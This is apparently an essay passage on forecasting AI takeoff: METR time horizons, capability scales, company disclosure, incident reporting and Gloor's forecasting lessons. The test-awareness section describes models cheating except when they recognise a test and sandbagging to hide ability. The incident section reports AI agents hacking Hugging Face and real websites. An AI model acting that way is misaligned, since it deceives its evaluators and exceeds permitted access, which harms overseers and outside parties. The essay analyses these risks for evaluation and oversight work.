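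The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6. Someone who saw only the two intervals couldn't be sure that the newer model was better, although Anthropic's own index showed an unusually large gain. A direct comparison on the same tasks would be more informative, because the same errors in the human times would affect both models. The uncertainty also affects dates, since at a doubling every four months, the two ends of the Mythos Preview interval are almost eleven months of progress apart.

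METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and in November Kinniment and colleagues added much longer ones. They reported that time horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months, and warned in the title of their update that AI's capabilities were getting harder to measure. If that rate continues, the best time horizon will be about 270 hours in a year, or almost seven weeks of full-time work. Timing five people on each of twenty tasks of that length would take about thirteen person-years, and by the time they finished, the tasks would probably be too easy to measure the newest models.

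The new tasks also cover more than programming. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are evidence that AI's judgement still lags behind its programming. The test-design result also means that AI can't yet supply the tests researchers are running short of.

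METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow has held up better than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling every 3.6 months, an error that large would move a forecast by a little over four months. The growth rate could still be underestimated if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

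METR now depends more on what companies tell it. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days. Outsiders can learn a lot this way, but they will find it harder to catch mistakes in the company's figures.

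### Scores without units

Even a test with plenty of hard tasks may not show how much AI has improved. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about two and thirty minutes, it found that the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a fairly small improvement, but would need a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold gain. If the time horizon kept doubling at the same rate once models were past this range, they must have been improving faster than before, and the straight line on METR's chart would not have shown this.

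Gregory Lewis thinks every scale of AI capability has this kind of problem. One degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but an extra point on a test isn't always the same gain in ability. If you get six questions right on a maths test and a friend gets four, you are probably better at maths, but that doesn't mean you are 50 percent better. Scores can usually rank models, but they don't show how far apart the models are.

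If each extra hour of time horizon were an equal gain in capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined. Progress looks much steadier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis argues that the two graphs are nearly the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis is the true one.

The index's units depend on Epoch AI's assumption that an S-shaped curve relates benchmark scores to capability. On a given benchmark, a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts as much as a rise from 73 to 88 percent. Other curves could fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. People also write new benchmarks to suit the models they have. If each new set of benchmarks covered a wider range of difficulty than the last, progress that was speeding up could look like a straight line.

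METR's estimates of the speedup at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, the range came from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. More scores of the same kind would not show which assumption is right.

Lewis's argument is less of a problem for forecasts about events. Even without a scale of capability, people can check whether AI has taken over all the programming at a company, or whether one model beats another at every task. But any estimate of how many steps remain before such an event assumes that the steps are the same size. Forecasters can partly get round this by fitting the trend on several scales and checking whether the predicted date changes much.

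### Models that notice a test

Models can sometimes detect that someone is testing them. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists, among the limitations of its analysis, that models may do this more often than Anthropic believes and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Suppose a model cheats on 5 percent of tasks unless it recognizes that the task is a test, in which case it never cheats. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, researchers will see it cheat on only 0.5 percent of tests. If a later model recognizes 99 out of 100, that figure will fall to 0.05 percent, and the problem will seem to be going away even though the later model cheats just as often in real use.

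Anthropic argued that a model's awareness that it is being tested only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this awareness undermines them much more if the model is dangerous, because a dangerous model has the most reason to behave well while people are watching. Closely monitoring how employees use a new model provides some independent evidence, and Mowshowitz considers it valuable.

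Test awareness is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. Solving a hard programming problem shows that a model has the ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Only a low score becomes doubtful, since a model might fail on purpose. That is still a serious problem for anyone worried about a takeoff, because a model that hid its ability to do AI research could make the transition seem further away than it is.

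### What companies know first

Outsiders can't test models that companies keep to themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were relying heavily on an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, for programming and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it.

Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about how good Model 2 was than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic had not trained Model 2 in general skills that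 it didn't need for internal work. If so, a model that speeds up research can look unremarkable on a general index, and outsiders who saw only that score would not have been alarmed.

The August report also shows that a careful public statement can leave out what people most want to know. The public version put the speedup from AI below a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under that. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

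These statements are consistent, and Anthropic's doubts about its own estimate were a reason for caution. But readers of the public version could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97, which one internal indicator implied. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

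The delay also mattered. The August report covered models up to July 15, and the public learned of the private estimate on November 5, just over sixteen weeks after that cutoff. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it made as much progress in those weeks as it once made in more than seven months. Its employees could already use newer models during that time.

Secrecy explains only part of the surprise in November. About six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup alongside Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR's own team, were surprised. In the same week as the assessment, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, though Cotra thinks it had already met it.

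### A different kind of change

Forecasters can also get the date roughly right but miss what the transition will be like. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor describes making this mistake with both Covid and AI.

Gloor expected countries with lockdowns to fare much better than countries without them. He overestimated the difference because he had not foreseen how much people would change their behaviour without being ordered to once hospitals filled up and their friends got sick. Suppose each infected person infects 1.3 others. After ten rounds of infection, each round produces almost fourteen times as many new cases as at the start. If frightened people cut their contacts enough to reduce infections by 30 percent, each case leads to 0.91 more, and the outbreak shrinks. A forecaster who fitted the early curve perfectly would still have been wrong, because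 rising cases changed how people behaved.

Gloor failed to foresee that something like ChatGPT would give people who had not been following AI a visceral sense of where it was heading. He therefore thinks Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay was wrong in at least one key respect, though he agrees that experts still had no firm consensus afterwards. He also failed to foresee how companies would deploy AI. Early discussions of AI risk spent a lot of time on whether a superhuman system could escape onto the internet, but companies gradually released increasingly useful systems and connected them to the internet themselves.

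Gloor thinks he predicted a narrow measure well but forgot to ask how the rest of the world would respond to it. As a result, he imagined things that were inconsistent, for example crowded hospitals alongside restaurants doing business as usual. He suggests writing out detailed scenarios, because such gaps are easier to notice in a story than in a growth rate. He acknowledges that hindsight may make these developments look more predictable than they were.

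One reader who replied to Gloor had argued in a co-written 2015 paper that companies would have strong financial reasons to deploy increasingly capable AI, and had returned to the subject in a 2018 book chapter. Another reader had bought the book but never saw the chapter. So at least one person had made a prediction close to the one Gloor missed, but it hadn't reached people who would have used it.

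His examples also show that people may react more strongly than forecasters expect. Another commenter calls the usual mistake "sleepwalk bias", the assumption that people will carry on as normal while a danger grows. A takeoff forecast that extends today's spending and laws could therefore be too early if alarmed governments step in, or too late if governments respond by racing each other. To predict either response, a forecaster needs to understand how governments behave as well as AI.

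### What disclosure would reveal

Most proposals for reducing surprise would get information from AI companies to the public sooner. Companies could regularly disclose how much of their research AI does. Anthropic published some of this voluntarily in *When AI builds itself*. If companies also disclosed when most employees first had access to each new model, outsiders could plot progress inside a company without waiting for releases. METR has recommended larger, more detailed staff surveys and other measures that might show a change earlier.

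Such disclosure would have revealed the gap between 1.2 and 1.97. It could still mislead people if each company chose its own definitions, which can change. In the August report, Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is fine, but he expects any leading company to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Company disclosures would also miss a small project working on a new kind of AI, which is where Byrnes expects a sudden leap to start.

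Outside reviewers can check what companies report. When METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The reviewers also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. They agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

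The terms of access affect how much the public learns. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but didn't. It redacted parts of the larger assessment that followed to protect commercial secrets, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. A subpoena could partly resolve this conflict between protecting secrets and checking the work by letting legislators see the evidence without making it public.

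Reviewers can miss things even with full access to documents. METR studied Anthropic through records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It also studied only one company, for eleven weeks. If progress keeps speeding up, occasional reviews will go out of date faster, so reviewers would need continuous access to the most important measurements.

Companies could also report incidents in which their AI systems do something dangerous or slip out of control, which can lead other companies to look for the same problem. After agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic went back through its own records and found incidents that nobody there had noticed at the time. According to Mowshowitz, its models had accidentally had open access to the internet in 141,006 test runs and had hacked real websites in three of them.

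That discovery is a good argument for incident reporting, but it also shows its main weakness, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Incident reports would also be of little use for measuring how fast research is moving, because AI systems that did exactly what their builders asked could make research ten times as fast without causing an incident.
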